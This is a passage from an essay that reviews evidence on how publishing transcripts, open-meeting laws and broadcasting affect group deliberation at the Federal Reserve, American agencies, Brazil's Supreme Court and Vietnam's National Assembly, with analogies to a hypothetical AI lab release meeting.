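Preparation and conformity have opposite effects, so Hansen and colleagues tried to work out which mattered more. They tested whether a member's topics turned up later in what colleagues said, both within a meeting, from the economic round to the policy round, and from one meeting's policy round to the next. The scoring resembles Google's original algorithm for ranking web pages, because a member counts as more influential if influential colleagues take up his topics.

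By this measure, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans after 1993, including over Greenspan. Within a meeting, the gain was 2% to 7%, depending on how one measures the similarity of two people's topics. Hansen and colleagues infer that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect. On this reading, newcomers spoke up less often in the policy round but brought better information, which their colleagues noticed.

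This is the best evidence that transparency improved the committee's discussions, but it deserves some caution. By this measure, a newcomer's topics became a better predictor of what colleagues would discuss later. That could happen because newcomers persuaded people, but also because they got better at guessing what the chair cared about. This doubt applies especially to the comparison between meetings. If the committee tends to stay on the same subjects from one meeting to the next, a newcomer who sticks closely to its agenda will look influential even without persuading anyone. The comparison within meetings is less vulnerable, because there newcomers had been bringing in a wider range of topics.

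The measure also does not cover ideas that nobody raised. A newcomer who kept a half-formed worry to herself would score lower only if her colleagues would have taken it up.

### Other things that changed around 1993

The committee's membership changed. President Clinton appointed several governors with academic backgrounds, who might have used more numbers anyway, and Gardner and Woolley note that the turnover added moderates. These changes could explain part of the fall in dissent counts, but not the main results of Hansen and colleagues, who followed only people who were on the committee both before and after the discovery.

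Swank and colleagues checked whether monetary policy had become less controversial after 1993 and found signs of the opposite. The later period included seven increases in interest rates, some of them unwelcome to the Clinton administration, while the earlier one had none. The committee departed from the direction it had signalled at its previous meeting eight times in the later period and five times in the earlier one. Interest rates were also outside the range of recommendations from the Taylor rule at least as often after 1993 as before. The rule is a formula that derives a recommended rate from inflation and from how far the economy is running above or below capacity.

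Tsang and Yang give another reason to doubt that the economy explains the decline. They trained a language model to recognise how members talk when they are about to vote no, then used it to score the reservations of members who voted yes. Between 1976 and 2018, these hidden reservations grew when inflation rose or unemployment fell, and members were more united in downturns. A recession came before the discovery and an expansion after it, so by this pattern dissent should have risen.

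Editing is a more serious problem for some of the figures. After 1993 the Fed began to "lightly edit" the transcripts to make them easier to follow. If staff deleted short interjections, the number of statements and questions would fall even if nobody had behaved differently. But deletions could not make the remaining text 30% longer, and they would not obviously affect newcomers more than veterans. Egesdal and colleagues also concluded, from the history of how staff produced the transcripts, that a change in transcription did not cause the shift in language.

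Other changes are harder to rule out. The economist John Taylor published his rule in 1993, and it may have made discussions more technical at every central bank. In February 1994 the Fed also began announcing its interest-rate decisions as soon as it made them (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh's gamble*). Until then, the public had waited about six weeks for the official record of a decision. Once markets could react the same day, members had a new reason, unrelated to the transcripts, to present a united front. The simple dissent counts cannot separate the effect of immediate announcements from the effect of the transcripts.

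Swank and colleagues acknowledge that Greenspan dominated the committee so much that outsiders sometimes struggled to tell his views from its own. He pressed for consensus, and his reputation gave members another reason to defer to him, regardless of who might read the transcript. But if deference had been growing steadily, a gap between newcomers and veterans should already have been opening before 1993. Hansen and colleagues checked this by repeating their analysis on the earlier meetings as if the change had happened in October 1990. They found almost no significant differences, which suggests that newcomers' behaviour did shift around the time of the discovery.

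Together, these checks make it likely that publication changed how members spoke, particularly newcomers. It is less certain how much of the fall in dissent publication caused. Both the dissent counts and the comparison of newcomers with veterans come from a single committee under one chair, and even the comparison, which is the more careful of the two, is based on the behaviour of 19 people.

### Whether the committee reasoned or decided worse

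Gardner and Woolley studied a longer period and reached a more reassuring conclusion. They built a dictionary of words and phrases that people use when giving reasons and searched for them in every FOMC transcript from 1978 to 2007. The share of sentences containing at least one rose from 14.3% before the change to 18.6% after it, but the increase began when Greenspan became chair in 1987, six years before the change. After they controlled for who was chair, economic conditions and several other factors, publication had no significant effect on this share in either direction.

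They did find that members immediately started using fewer contractions, such as "don't" and "we'll", a sign of more formal speech, but this largely wore off. They found no change in how often members addressed each other by name or in how often the speaker changed. The result on speaker changes is hard to reconcile with the fall in back-and-forth reported by Hansen and colleagues, who cite the same research as showing fewer speakers per 100 words in the years around the discovery. The difference may come from the longer period or from the statistical controls.

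The two teams mostly measured different things, though. A member reading from a prepared page may give more reasons per sentence than one arguing without notes. Greenspan feared losing the untidy exchanges in which someone suggests an idea, a colleague shows why it is wrong and both learn something. Such exchanges can become rarer even as reasoning words become more common. Gardner and Woolley's result is good evidence that meetings did not become empty ritual, but it does not show that members remained as willing to be wrong in front of each other.

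Better discussion is valuable mainly because it leads to better decisions, but decisions are hard to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened in, say, 1994 with a different interest rate. Iaryczower and colleagues built a statistical model of what each member knew, wanted and cared about, and fitted it to the committee's record from 1970 to 2008. They used it to estimate how often members would recommend the right policy with and without publication of the transcripts.

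They estimate that publication improved recommendations overall. It improved them in recessions and worsened them in booms, but the model classifies more of the period as recession. Governors, who seem to care more about their reputations, conformed more once outsiders could read the discussion, whereas regional presidents conformed less. This fits the dissent counts, which fell much more steeply among governors.

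These estimates are directly relevant, but they also depend most heavily on assumptions. In the model, each member receives some information and makes a recommendation. The model does not account for members working harder because others are watching, so it may understate the benefits of publication. Like the simpler reputation models, it also leaves out thinking aloud, so it may miss the main drawback that Greenspan described.

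People who attended the meetings tend to see both effects. Donald Kohn, a former vice chair, was on the Fed's staff when it first debated what to do with the transcripts. "Did it impede discussion? Yes, to some extent," he said in Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026). He added that members relied more on prepared statements after the change and so were better prepared. He also thinks recent chairs made meetings somewhat less spontaneous by canvassing members beforehand. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in 2026 and wants to limit what the Fed records, is harsher, saying that members hedge because they do not want to look wrong in hindsight. Todd observes that even a casual reader will notice a more formal tone in many members' remarks after 1993.

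### From a five-year lag to the same afternoon

FOMC transcripts are released after about five years. Hansen and colleagues chose to study reputation partly because remarks that old are too stale to move markets. Even with that delay, the prospect of publication seems to have led members to ask fewer questions. An AI transcript can reach a speaker's manager the same day, while the decision is still open, and it would be surprising if that had less effect than a release five years later. But the audiences also differ. The Fed's transcripts are public, while most AI transcripts stay inside an organisation, and some people may care much more about what newspapers print than about what colleagues read.

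FOMC members are also unusually secure in their jobs. A full term as a governor lasts 14 years, and both governors and regional presidents have staffs of economists to help them prepare. Even members who were new to the Federal Reserve system were not junior in any ordinary sense. A junior evaluator at an AI lab has less protection and a shorter track record. The career-concerns models imply that she should react more strongly to being recorded, both by preparing and by holding back.

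How much an evaluator can prepare depends on the meeting. The Fed's gains came largely from a round in which members present analysis they have had weeks to assemble. A scheduled review of a model's test results could work the same way, with each reviewer bringing a written assessment. But the evaluator in the release meeting had noticed the crashed test runs only the night before. She had no time to turn her suspicion into a finding, so she could offer only a tentative remark beginning with "I think".

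## How discussion moves to meetings that are not recorded

Someone who does not want a tentative remark on the record can make it somewhere else. When Greenspan warned Congress about transcripts, he predicted "one-on-one pre-meeting discussions", after which members would use the formal meeting only to announce what they had already agreed. People may speak more freely in pre-meetings than they did in the formal meeting, so pre-meetings are not always harmful. How much they damage a decision depends mostly on who is missing from them.

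### When two members agree beforehand

In Visser and Swank's model, disagreement makes experts look less able. Swank and colleagues applied this reasoning to a three-member committee that chooses between keeping the status quo and changing it. An able member always sees which option is right, a weak member's view is no better than a coin toss, and nobody knows which members are able. All three want the right decision, but they also want the public to think them able. The public never finds out whether the decision was right, so it judges members by how much they agree.

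Suppose half of all members are able, so that any one member's view is right three times in four. If all three members give the same view in public, an observer should put the chance that each is able at 64%. If one disagrees with the other two, the observer should put the chance that the dissenter is able at 17%, and the chance that each of the others is able at 50%.

When the committee has to publish a verbatim transcript and its members don't talk beforehand, they still say what they think. Each expects his colleagues to see what he sees more often than not, so honesty gives him the best chance of avoiding the 17%. Once they have spoken, their reputations are settled, so they vote for the better option. Up to this point, the model's results support transparency.

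But suppose two of the members can talk in private before the formal meeting. If they find that they disagree, they know that the third member will side with one of them and leave the other looking weak. They can prevent this by agreeing on one view and both presenting it in the meeting. The transcript then shows at most one dissenter, the third member. If the third member joins the private talk too, the transcript shows no dissent. The three have in effect met in secret, so their decision is as good as it would have been under secrecy, but the public learns nothing about who thought what.

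Leaving out the third member is worse. In the paper, the two insiders are Fed governors who work in Washington, and the third member is a regional president who does not. A release meeting at an AI lab could have similar roles, with two managers who share an office and an evaluator in another city. Suppose the lab will release its model on schedule unless they choose to delay, and two readings out of three in favour of delay would justify one. If the managers' readings differ, the evaluator's should decide the matter. But the managers have already agreed to say the same thing. They both back the scheduled release, because in the paper's model needlessly abandoning the default is the worse mistake, and they outvote the evaluator two to one even when her reading favours delay.

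With the same numbers as before, a secret meeting of all three would make the wrong choice 16% of the time. If the managers talk privately first, the group delays only when each of them had separately favoured delay, so it goes ahead with 44% of the releases it should have delayed. It needlessly delays 6% of the releases that were ready, rather than 16%, but the average error rate still rises to 25%. As long as two readings are enough to justify a delay, the needless delays avoided never make up for the necessary ones missed. If the lab's default were to hold a model back, the managers' private talks would instead lead it to hold back models that were ready.

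The evaluator may also lose confidence in a sound judgement. Suppose she favours delay and hears both managers favour release. If she treats their statements as independent opinions, she will put the chance that delay is right at only 25%. She would put it at 58% if she knew that both managers back release whenever they disagree with each other in private.

The managers will arrange their private talk only if they care enough about their reputations to accept worse decisions. Secrecy can also lead to bad decisions in this model when a change is justified only if all three members favour it. Outsiders who see a change will assume that all three did, and think better of them, so a secret committee is tempted to make changes that only two members support. In such cases a pre-meeting without the third member can be better or worse than secrecy, because he can still object in the formal meeting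 and stop the change.

### The Monday before the Fed's meeting

Laurence Meyer, a Fed governor from 1996 to 2002, described pre-meetings in a memoir that Swank and colleagues quote. At first Greenspan visited the governors before each FOMC meeting to make sure he had the votes. Later he instead used the board's own Monday meeting, a day before the FOMC met, to tell them where he was leaning. Meyer found these Monday discussions, in which the regional presidents did not take part, "a much truer give-and-take" than the FOMC's, with governors questioning one another instead of delivering prepared presentations. Alan Blinder, another former governor, wrote that towards the end of Greenspan's time members also vetted drafts of the committee's public statement before the meeting.

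This fits the fall in voiced dissent after 1993, which was steepest among governors. But Meyer arrived three years after the discovery of the transcripts, so he could not compare discussion before and after it. A chair who wants consensus also has reason to canvass his colleagues whether or not anyone is recording. Meyer's account is good evidence that the freer discussion took place in the smaller meeting, but it does not show whether the transcripts caused it to move there.

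Hansen and colleagues checked whether private talks with governors could explain their results. They dropped every governor except Greenspan and repeated their comparison of newcomers with veterans among the regional presidents. The main results became stronger. Since the presidents did not take part in the governors' discussions, those discussions cannot be the main reason newcomers pulled back after 1993. Hansen and colleagues suggest that presidents may care more than governors about their reputations because they answer to their own boards and also face scrutiny from Congress.

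This finding is compatible with Meyer's account. Governors may have taken their disagreements to the Monday meeting while presidents, who had no such meeting, became more guarded in the formal meeting. Some presidents may also have said less because they sensed that the governors had already decided, although it is not obvious why that would affect newcomers more than veterans.

### Open meetings at American agencies

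The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 covers about 70 federal agencies, each run by a board or commission. An agency must usually announce a meeting a week ahead and let the public watch if enough members attend to take a decision and they deliberate on official business. Members can avoid these requirements by talking in smaller groups, sending staff to talk for them or voting in writing, which agencies call notation voting.

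In *Improvements in the Administration of the Government in the Sunshine Act* (1984), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, concluded that less collegial decision-making was "one of the clearest and most significant results" of the Act. Agency members had become reluctant to discuss certain important matters. In some agencies they had replaced group discussion with one-on-one conversations, messages through staff and memos. This tended to weaken the members as a group and strengthen the chair and the staff. Congress had expected members to get used to open meetings eventually, but according to ACUS they had not.

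Thirty years later, ACUS reported on a survey of 32 agencies, 14 of which settled more than three quarters of their business by written vote. Commissioners would settle many routine matters in writing even without the Act, so the figure does not show how much the Act increased written voting. Officials repeated many of the earlier complaints, and several were unsure whether the Act allowed members to hold a brainstorming session. But officials also said they could generally do their work under the Act.

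*Petition to force open meetings for Nuclear Regulatory Commission fails* (The News Media & The Law, 2000) recounts that twelve current and former commissioners complained in February 1995 that the Act kept members from discussing some matters at all. Jane Kirtley, who then ran the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, replied that the problem was the commissioners' unwillingness to follow the law. She may have been right, but if openness makes people less candid, we would expect them to be unwilling to argue in public.

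That year, a special committee at ACUS proposed a trial in which members of participating agencies could meet in private if they published a detailed summary within five days and stopped using written votes for important matters. ACUS shut down temporarily before its full membership could consider the idea, but in 2014 it was still suggesting that Congress might authorise such a trial.

The rule most restricts three-member bodies, where any two members can take a decision and so cannot easily discuss one in private. The Cato Institute's *How Badly Drafted Sunshine Act Hobbles Federal Agency* gives a former insider's account of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which rules on disputed workplace-safety penalties. Commissioners could no longer visit or ring each other about a case, so they sent their lawyers to talk instead. Colorado has a similar law for state bodies. A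 state agency recently warned that this law may make the three-member Public Utilities Commission's decisions slower and worse, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Sunset report recommends open meetings law exception for Colorado Public Utilities Commission*.

Some commissions still debated in public. A former Federal Communications Commission official, writing for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, recalls that after the Act took effect, the commission met almost every week under Charles Ferris, a chair who loved debate. Before one major decision, the commissioners discussed the substance in an open meeting for four and a half hours, questioning staff and adjusting the decision as they went.

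### The nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees safety at American nuclear power plants, applied the Act more strictly than it had to. Judge Merrick Garland wrote in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2000) that from 1977 the NRC treated any discussion of its business by three or more of its five members, however informal, as a meeting under the Act. It also released unedited transcripts of its public meetings, generally within 72 hours, which is much closer to the speed of AI transcription than the Fed's five-year delay.

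In 1982 a federal court ruled that the Government in the Sunshine Act did not let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) automatically close its budget meetings. In response, the commissioners stopped meeting to discuss the budget. The NRC's *Annual Report Government in the Sunshine Act* (1994) confirmed that they had not done so since the ruling, and it listed budget matters among those they typically settled by written vote.

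The same report counts 118 meetings in 1993, with each agenda topic as a separate meeting. Of these, 72 were staff briefings. For a written vote, each commissioner sent their views to the commission's secretary. If the law required a formal vote in an open meeting, as it did for final regulations, the commissioners then held a short public session to ratify what they had written. Nine of these sessions appear in the report because the NRC announced their topics at short notice. They involved "little or no discussion".

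From late 1989, the NRC published most of the papers its commissioners voted on in writing, along with each commissioner's vote sheet, once the decision was final. Readers could learn more about a commissioner's reasons from these documents than from a hurried meeting. But a commissioner with a half-formed worry would have had to write it on a form the public would soon read, without first hearing whether a colleague had an answer.

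The commissioners themselves thought they had lost some kinds of discussion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Government in the Sunshine Act Regulations* (1999) announced that they would begin holding some discussions in private, so that they could have informal, preliminary and "big picture" conversations of a kind that "currently are not held at all". Garland lists some of the intended topics, such as the agency's successes and failures and its main challenges over the next five and ten years. If the commissioners' account is accurate, they had gone two decades without an open-ended discussion together about what their agency was getting wrong.

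Eight of the nine responses to the plan were critical. One objection was that the NRC had never shown that the Act had made its decisions less collegial. The commission cited ACUS, the American Bar Association and its own analyses, but these rested largely on the testimony of officials, who had an interest in meeting without an audience. ACUS had also acknowledged in 1984 that there was no accepted way to measure the quality of decisions under the Act. *This Is No Time to Push Nuclear Secrecy*, a 1986 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, gave a contrary account, describing the commissioners as meeting frequently to exchange ideas and debate options. The evidence that discussion at American agencies moved is strong, since it includes counts of written votes and a documented end to budget meetings, but the evidence that safety suffered is much weaker.

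### The EU Council of Ministers

In the Council of Ministers, national ministers negotiate and pass EU laws. A 2005 paper by David Stasavage, summarised by Swank and colleagues, examined attempts to make the Council more transparent. He observed that ministers tended to appear united even when they disagreed, and argued that the Council used subsidiary committees to keep disagreements private. This is what the pre-meeting model predicts. But committees of national officials had prepared the Council's decisions for decades, so openness may only have strengthened an existing practice.

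Swank and colleagues describe something similar in the Netherlands, where parliament debates in public. Dutch politicians promise before elections to argue in the open, but once a government is in place they again settle many decisions in private.

### Who is left out

At the Fed, people who worked farther away missed the freer discussion. The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant found a similar problem at the NRC. According to the chapter of its report called *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, top managers worked in Washington and most of the staff worked in the Maryland suburbs and beyond, which made it harder to exchange ideas. Rules about fair procedure also barred commissioners from discussing licensing issues with some of their key staff, and the investigators thought the NRC applied these rules too severely. According to its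 1994 annual report, the NRC had narrowed the rules by 1988 to cover only staff who were investigating or litigating the case.

Neither problem came from the Sunshine Act, but both show how easily decision-makers can lose touch with the people who know the equipment. A formal meeting with a wide invitation list partly makes up for this, because a specialist can hear a mistaken assumption and correct it. She hears only the conclusion if the real discussion moves to a phone call between two managers or to a private written channel, such as the disappearing chats at Google that a later section covers.

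Junior staff are also at a disadvantage because somebody else may have to speak for them. ACUS found that staff gained influence as commissioners stopped talking to each other, but these were presumably senior staff close enough to a commissioner to carry messages. A junior evaluator's doubt might pass through her manager and then the head of testing before it reached the person deciding on a release. Either of them could drop "I might be wrong" or soften the worry to suit the listener, and neither would be able to answer a detailed question about the logs.

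When discussion moves to unrecorded meetings, people outside the organisation lose the chance to check what the insiders have missed. One of the NRC's first private discussions under its new policy was about hurricane preparedness, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that sued to stop the policy. The News Media & The Law reports that the group argued that without a record the public could not know what the commissioners had said about the safety of power plants in a natural disaster. The NRC had promised to note only the date, subject and participants of such discussions, and only for a trial period of at least six months. Garland wrote that some of the group's arguments would give the court pause if it were free to decide the question for the first time, but he ruled for the NRC because the Supreme Court had defined a "meeting" narrowly.

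Private conversations can also bring out warnings that a formal meeting would have missed. A junior evaluator may find it easier to tell a sympathetic senior colleague that a number looks wrong than to interrupt an eleven-person call that software is transcribing. If the colleague orders a recount or raises the doubt in the meeting, the group is better off than if she had kept quiet. But she has to know whom to approach, and her colleague has to pass the doubt on. A new hire who joins the release meeting by video from another city may not know that the managers spoke the evening before.

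## What cameras and public records did to courts and legislatures

In some courts and legislatures, people have talked more in front of an audience, and in others little has changed. Members of the Fed's committee, by contrast, mostly became more guarded once they knew that outsiders would read their words. A pre-meeting suits people who want to avoid an audience, but judges on live television and legislators seeking re-election may want an audience because it lets them display their learning or loyalty.

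### Better reasons, harder positions

In his 1998 essay *Deliberation and Constitution Making*, the political theorist Jon Elster made an influential argument about audiences by comparing two assemblies that wrote constitutions at almost the same time. The 1787 Philadelphia convention met behind closed doors and kept its proceedings secret, while the French assembly of 1789 to 1791 debated in front of crowded public galleries.

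Elster argues that an audience makes speakers give better reasons, or at least more presentable ones. A delegate from a large state can say in private that he wants more seats because his state would gain from them, but in public he needs a principle, such as equal representation for equal numbers of people. He may have to stand by that principle later when it works against his state. Elster calls this the civilising force of hypocrisy, because it constrains even people who do not mean what they say.

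But an audience also makes it harder to back down. James Madison, who was at Philadelphia, recalled decades later that members who had committed themselves in public would have felt obliged to stay consistent. In secret, nobody had to keep an opinion after he had stopped believing it. Several of the framers thought that open meetings would have made many of their compromises impossible, according to Harden and Kirkland (2020), in *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?*

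Both effects could appear at the hypothetical release meeting. An engineer who mainly wants to meet the launch date would have to argue on the record that the test result is sound, a claim others can check. But if the evaluator then showed him why it was unsound, he would find it harder to concede, knowing that others might read the transcript. On Elster's argument, recording should lead people to give better reasons for their positions but make them slower to abandon those positions.

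### Brazil's televised judges

Most high courts let the public watch lawyers argue and later read the judgment. Few courts let the public watch the judges debate, and even fewer broadcast the debate, as da Silva (2018) points out in *Big Brother is Watching the Court*. The eleven judges of Brazil's Supreme Court deliberate in open session, and a public television channel has broadcast their sessions live since 14 August 2002. Samuel Alito, a justice of the US Supreme Court, found it hard to believe that the televised discussion was the real one.

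Marco Aurélio, then president of the Brazilian court, seems to have decided on live broadcasting by himself. A colleague recalled him saying that he had not called a vote because he knew he would lose. Because most of the judges did not choose the change, it is a fairly good natural experiment. The court had always admitted visitors, and broadcasting expanded its potential audience to the whole country.

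In each case, one judge prepares a report, reads it aloud and then reads out a vote with reasons. The others then vote, from most junior to most senior. Each can read out a prepared vote or agree with a colleague, and they often interrupt one another with questions. Any of them can stop the proceedings by asking for more time to think.

Lopes (2018), in *Television and Judicial Behavior*, examined 1,678 cases that the full court decided between 1988 and 2015, nearly all of them direct challenges to the constitutionality of a law. To separate the effect of television from that of everything else that changed after 2002, Lopes compared challenges to federal laws with challenges to state laws. He assumed that few people would watch a dispute about one state's law, so television would affect the judges mainly in federal cases. If federal cases changed more than state cases after 2002, he attributed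 the difference to television.

| Average | Federal laws, before TV | Federal laws, after TV | State laws, before TV | State laws, after TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages per judge's vote | 2.6 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Pages of discussion per case | 1.2 | 12.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Dissenting votes per case | 1.07 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

After adjusting for the year, the judges involved, the type of case and other factors, Lopes estimates that television added 2.2 pages to each vote in a federal case and 5.3 pages to the discussion. He then dropped the first five years, when the court was working out what a new constitution meant, and the last five, when a large corruption trial took up much of its time. The estimates fell to 1.5 and 3.0 pages but remained statistically significant. The rise in dissent disappeared, so there is no good evidence that television changed how often the judges disagreed.

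*The Influence of "TV Justiça" in STF's Decision-Making Process* (Hartmann, Almeida and colleagues, 2017) also found longer votes and discussions, but Lopes notes that it relied on a simple before-and-after comparison.

His own comparison has weaknesses too. It assumes that without television, federal and state cases would have changed by the same amount. But discussions in federal cases had already begun to lengthen in the late 1990s, while those in state cases had not. The judges may also have shifted time from state cases to federal ones, which people watched. If so, the gap between the two overstates how much federal cases changed.

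Lopes finds a significant effect on the length of votes only when he includes cases up to the end of 2005, more than three years after broadcasting began. He attributes the delay to limited early coverage, since only a couple of cable companies carried the channel at first and the big networks started showing clips later. This is plausible, but a longer delay leaves more time for other causes. Lopes's cases are also unusual. His sample contains fewer than 2,000, while *Dissenting Votes on the Brazilian Supreme Court* (Rosevear, Hartmann and Werneck Arguelhes, 2024) covers over 420,000 decisions by groups of the court's judges between 1988 and 2023.

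The judges' accounts make the main result more believable. Researchers at a Brazilian law school interviewed 15 current and former members of the court, and seven mentioned longer votes. Some said that colleagues who would once have just agreed now read out their reasons in full.

Some of the judges doubted that the extra discussion did much good, although more reasons and more discussion seem like the opposite of what happened at the Fed. Eros Grau said people now debated to show off instead of to add knowledge. Cezar Peluso noticed more discussion but less willingness to change one's mind. Luís Roberto Barroso approves of the broadcasts but said they made sessions less spontaneous and made it harder for judges to adjust their positions and reach a consensus. Two retired judges wanted the court to edit the recordings before broadcasting them, partly to keep the harsher arguments out of public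 view.

This is close to what Elster would expect, although one half of his argument has better support than the other. The increase in the length of opinions can be measured, but a longer opinion is not necessarily a better one. The evidence that positions hardened comes from the recollections of a few judges. Lopes observes that members of the court mostly write their votes before they know how their colleagues will decide, so many positions must have been fairly fixed before filming began.

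Brazil's judges are experts whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, much like the Fed's governors, and they serve until a compulsory retirement age. Lopes still concludes that they behave like politicians, who treat airtime as free advertising. Expertise and job security evidently do not determine how someone responds to an audience.

One likely reason for the difference is that a judge's reputation depends less on later events. An interest-rate forecast can turn out wrong within a year, but no later event will show as clearly that a judge misread the constitution. Judges also have to give reasons in public, so a long opinion can pass for diligence. The junior evaluator is more like a member of the Fed's committee, because a recount could prove her wrong the next morning.

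### Courts that broadcast only the hearing

The United States has much more experience with cameras in court, but nearly all of it is with hearings. Most state courts allow video under some conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Video Broadcasting from the Federal Courts*. The US Supreme Court does not allow cameras, but it has streamed live audio of oral arguments since May 2020, when the pandemic forced it to hear cases by telephone. The justices still discuss and vote on cases in a closed conference that even their clerks cannot attend.

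The Supreme Court's switch to live audio in May 2020 is weak evidence of how a larger audience affects hearings, because the format changed at the same time. In the telephone hearings, the justices took turns asking questions in order of seniority, which they had not done before. Clarence Thomas, who had gone years at a time without speaking in hearings, began asking questions regularly, probably because of the new turn-taking.

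Lower federal courts have run two pilots with cameras. In the first, from 1991 to 1994, news organisations could ask the judge for permission to film civil cases in six trial courts and two appeals courts. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research body, evaluated the pilot. Participating judges and lawyers mostly reported that cameras had little or no effect on how people behaved.

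*Video Recording Courtroom Proceedings in United States District Courts* (Johnson, Krafka and Stienstra, 2016) describes the second pilot, which ran in 14 trial courts from July 2011 to July 2015. This time the courts made the recordings themselves. Under the rules published by U.S. Courts, a judge could decline to take part, the parties to a trial had to consent, and nobody could film jurors.

After the project, 49% of the judges who took part favoured televising proceedings, according to AP's *Judges give negative reviews to cameras in courts project*. But a committee of judges recommended keeping the general ban on cameras in trial courts. It said cameras often made witnesses more distracted or nervous, according to New Jersey 101.5's article of the same title.

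Both pilots collected people's impressions instead of measuring what they said in court, and both were voluntary. A judge who disliked being filmed could stay out, and in the second pilot a party worried about a nervous witness could refuse consent. Participants were probably the people least bothered by cameras, so the pilots may understate the effect of recording that people cannot avoid.

Even a perfect study of hearings would reveal little about deliberation. Hearings are usually public, so a camera enlarges an audience that everyone in the room already expected. The lawyers have prepared their arguments, and the judges can question them without revealing how they will vote. In a conference, a judge has to tell colleagues which way she leans, often before she is sure, and may learn that one of them has seen something she missed. At a lab, presenting finished test results resembles a hearing,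 while an exchange in which an evaluator doubts a number and an engineer answers her resembles a conference. Brazil is the main place where researchers have studied how cameras affect that kind of discussion.

### An experiment in Vietnam's National Assembly

In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) report a randomised experiment on publicity in Vietnam, a one-party state. They worked with VietnamNet, the country's leading online newspaper, to publicise what some members of the National Assembly said but not what the others said.

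Vietnamese citizens elect the assembly's delegates, but officials under the Communist Party's control decide who can stand and against whom. Delegates comment on draft laws, which takes work but rarely embarrasses anyone important. They can also question government ministers in separate meetings, held over two days near the end of each month-long session, though about 70% of delegates never do. These questions can seriously damage a minister. One transport minister had to resign after failing to defend his role in a corruption scandal.

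Of the 493 delegates, Malesky and colleagues excluded members of the Politburo (the party's top leadership) and a handful of famous delegates whom the newspaper wanted to include anyway. They drew 144 of the rest at random for publicity, leaving 318 for comparison. They balanced the two groups by who had nominated the delegates, whether they served full-time, whether they were past retirement age and how many questions they had asked before.

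From January 2010, VietnamNet gave each of the 144 delegates a web page with a photograph, background information and news articles. It offered them all an interview, but only 59 accepted. The pages attracted over 800,000 visits before the session opened in May. When it opened, the newspaper hand-delivered a letter to each delegate, saying that many people were following the page and that it would show everything the delegate said. It then posted their speeches and questions every day. A scorecard showed how many speeches and questions each delegate had made, how many of the questions criticised the government, and how the delegate compared with the most active, average and least active members.

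This material was public. Television had shown parts of the sessions since the 1990s, and the assembly already posted transcripts of the questions on its website, though in files of 200 pages or more that were hard to find. The researchers and several assistants had to read transcripts for over a month to work out what each delegate had said. The experiment tested what happens when an existing public record becomes easy to search by name. AI transcription similarly makes recorded meetings easier to search.

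On average, publicity had no detectable effect on how many questions delegates asked or how critical they were. But the more people in a delegate's province had the internet, the more publicity reduced both. For each additional internet subscription per 100 residents, delegates with web pages asked 0.18 fewer questions, relative to their previous session and to delegates without pages, and the share of their questions that were critical fell by 1.9 percentage points. In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, with about eight subscriptions per 100 residents, this amounts to one fewer question per delegate and a 12-point fall in the critical share.

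Malesky and colleagues think this happened because the web pages mattered only if someone read them. In one of their models, each extra internet subscription per 100 residents was associated with about 1,900 more page views. A delegate from a poor rural province could reasonably assume that few people at home would see his page, while one from Hanoi had to expect that friends, co-workers and local leaders would. The estimated effect of publicity on the number of questions is zero at about 1.5 subscriptions per 100 residents. The average delegate's province had about 1.3, which explains why there was no effect overall.

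In debates about draft laws, by contrast, delegates with web pages spoke more often where internet access was high, by roughly 0.6 speeches each at the two big cities' level of access. The publicity seems to have moved them from risky contributions to safe ones. Newcomers at the Fed similarly shifted from questions towards prepared presentations after 1993.

The randomisation does not rule out every other explanation for these results, because the researchers randomly assigned web pages but not internet access. Provinces with high access differ from others in many ways, and the biggest effects are for the two largest cities. The researchers adjusted for wealth, population and several other differences. They also found the same pattern when they replaced internet access with the share of people living in towns or the share with a college education, which makes it harder to tell whether delegates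 were responding to readers or whether big-city delegates are more cautious for some other reason.

In *Sunshine works*, a World Bank paper, Anderson (2013) disputes the pessimistic reading. He argues that the same estimates predict a positive but insignificant effect for more than 80% of delegates. He also points out that critical speech was more common where more people had the internet, and that the two groups differed in some ways before the experiment began. His figure is compatible with a real chilling effect in the big cities, but it means most delegates behaved much as before.

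The size of the effect is uncertain too. When Malesky and colleagues compared delegates with their average over the previous five sessions, rather than with the previous session alone, the effect on questions was about a third as large. Only about one delegate in ten asked a question in the session they studied, so the results depend on the behaviour of a few dozen people.

Any fear among delegates with web pages may have been justified. In the 2011 election, they were 9.5 percentage points less likely than other delegates to win renomination, although this difference is only weakly significant. Each question a renominated delegate had asked was associated with a vote share 4.8 points higher, but only among delegates without pages. Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters caused these differences. They found that party officials had tended to place outspoken delegates with web pages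 in districts that were harder to win, and they suggest that leaders who tolerate criticism in a closed forum may punish it when the public can hear. They warn that these results are tentative, because delegates who judged the danger correctly would have kept quiet and avoided punishment.

Publicity can have the opposite effect where elections are competitive, as in Uganda. Two other researchers published scorecards for a random selection of Ugandan members of parliament. Malesky and colleagues report that, in a pilot analysis, those members became 50% more likely to take part in later sessions.

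### Open meetings and televised sessions in the United States

American state legislatures provide a longer record of openness under ordinary democratic conditions. Most states passed open-meeting laws between the 1950s and the 1980s. Some legislatures later exempted themselves, while city councils and school boards still had to meet in public. The supporting material for Harden and Kirkland's study lists 21 states that exempt all or part of the legislature.

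Because states opened and closed their legislatures in different years, Harden and Kirkland could compare each state with itself and with others over time. They measured the share of bills that passed, how far apart the parties were, how loyally members voted with their party, whether the budget was late, and how often spending changed in sudden jumps, which can be a sign of gridlock.

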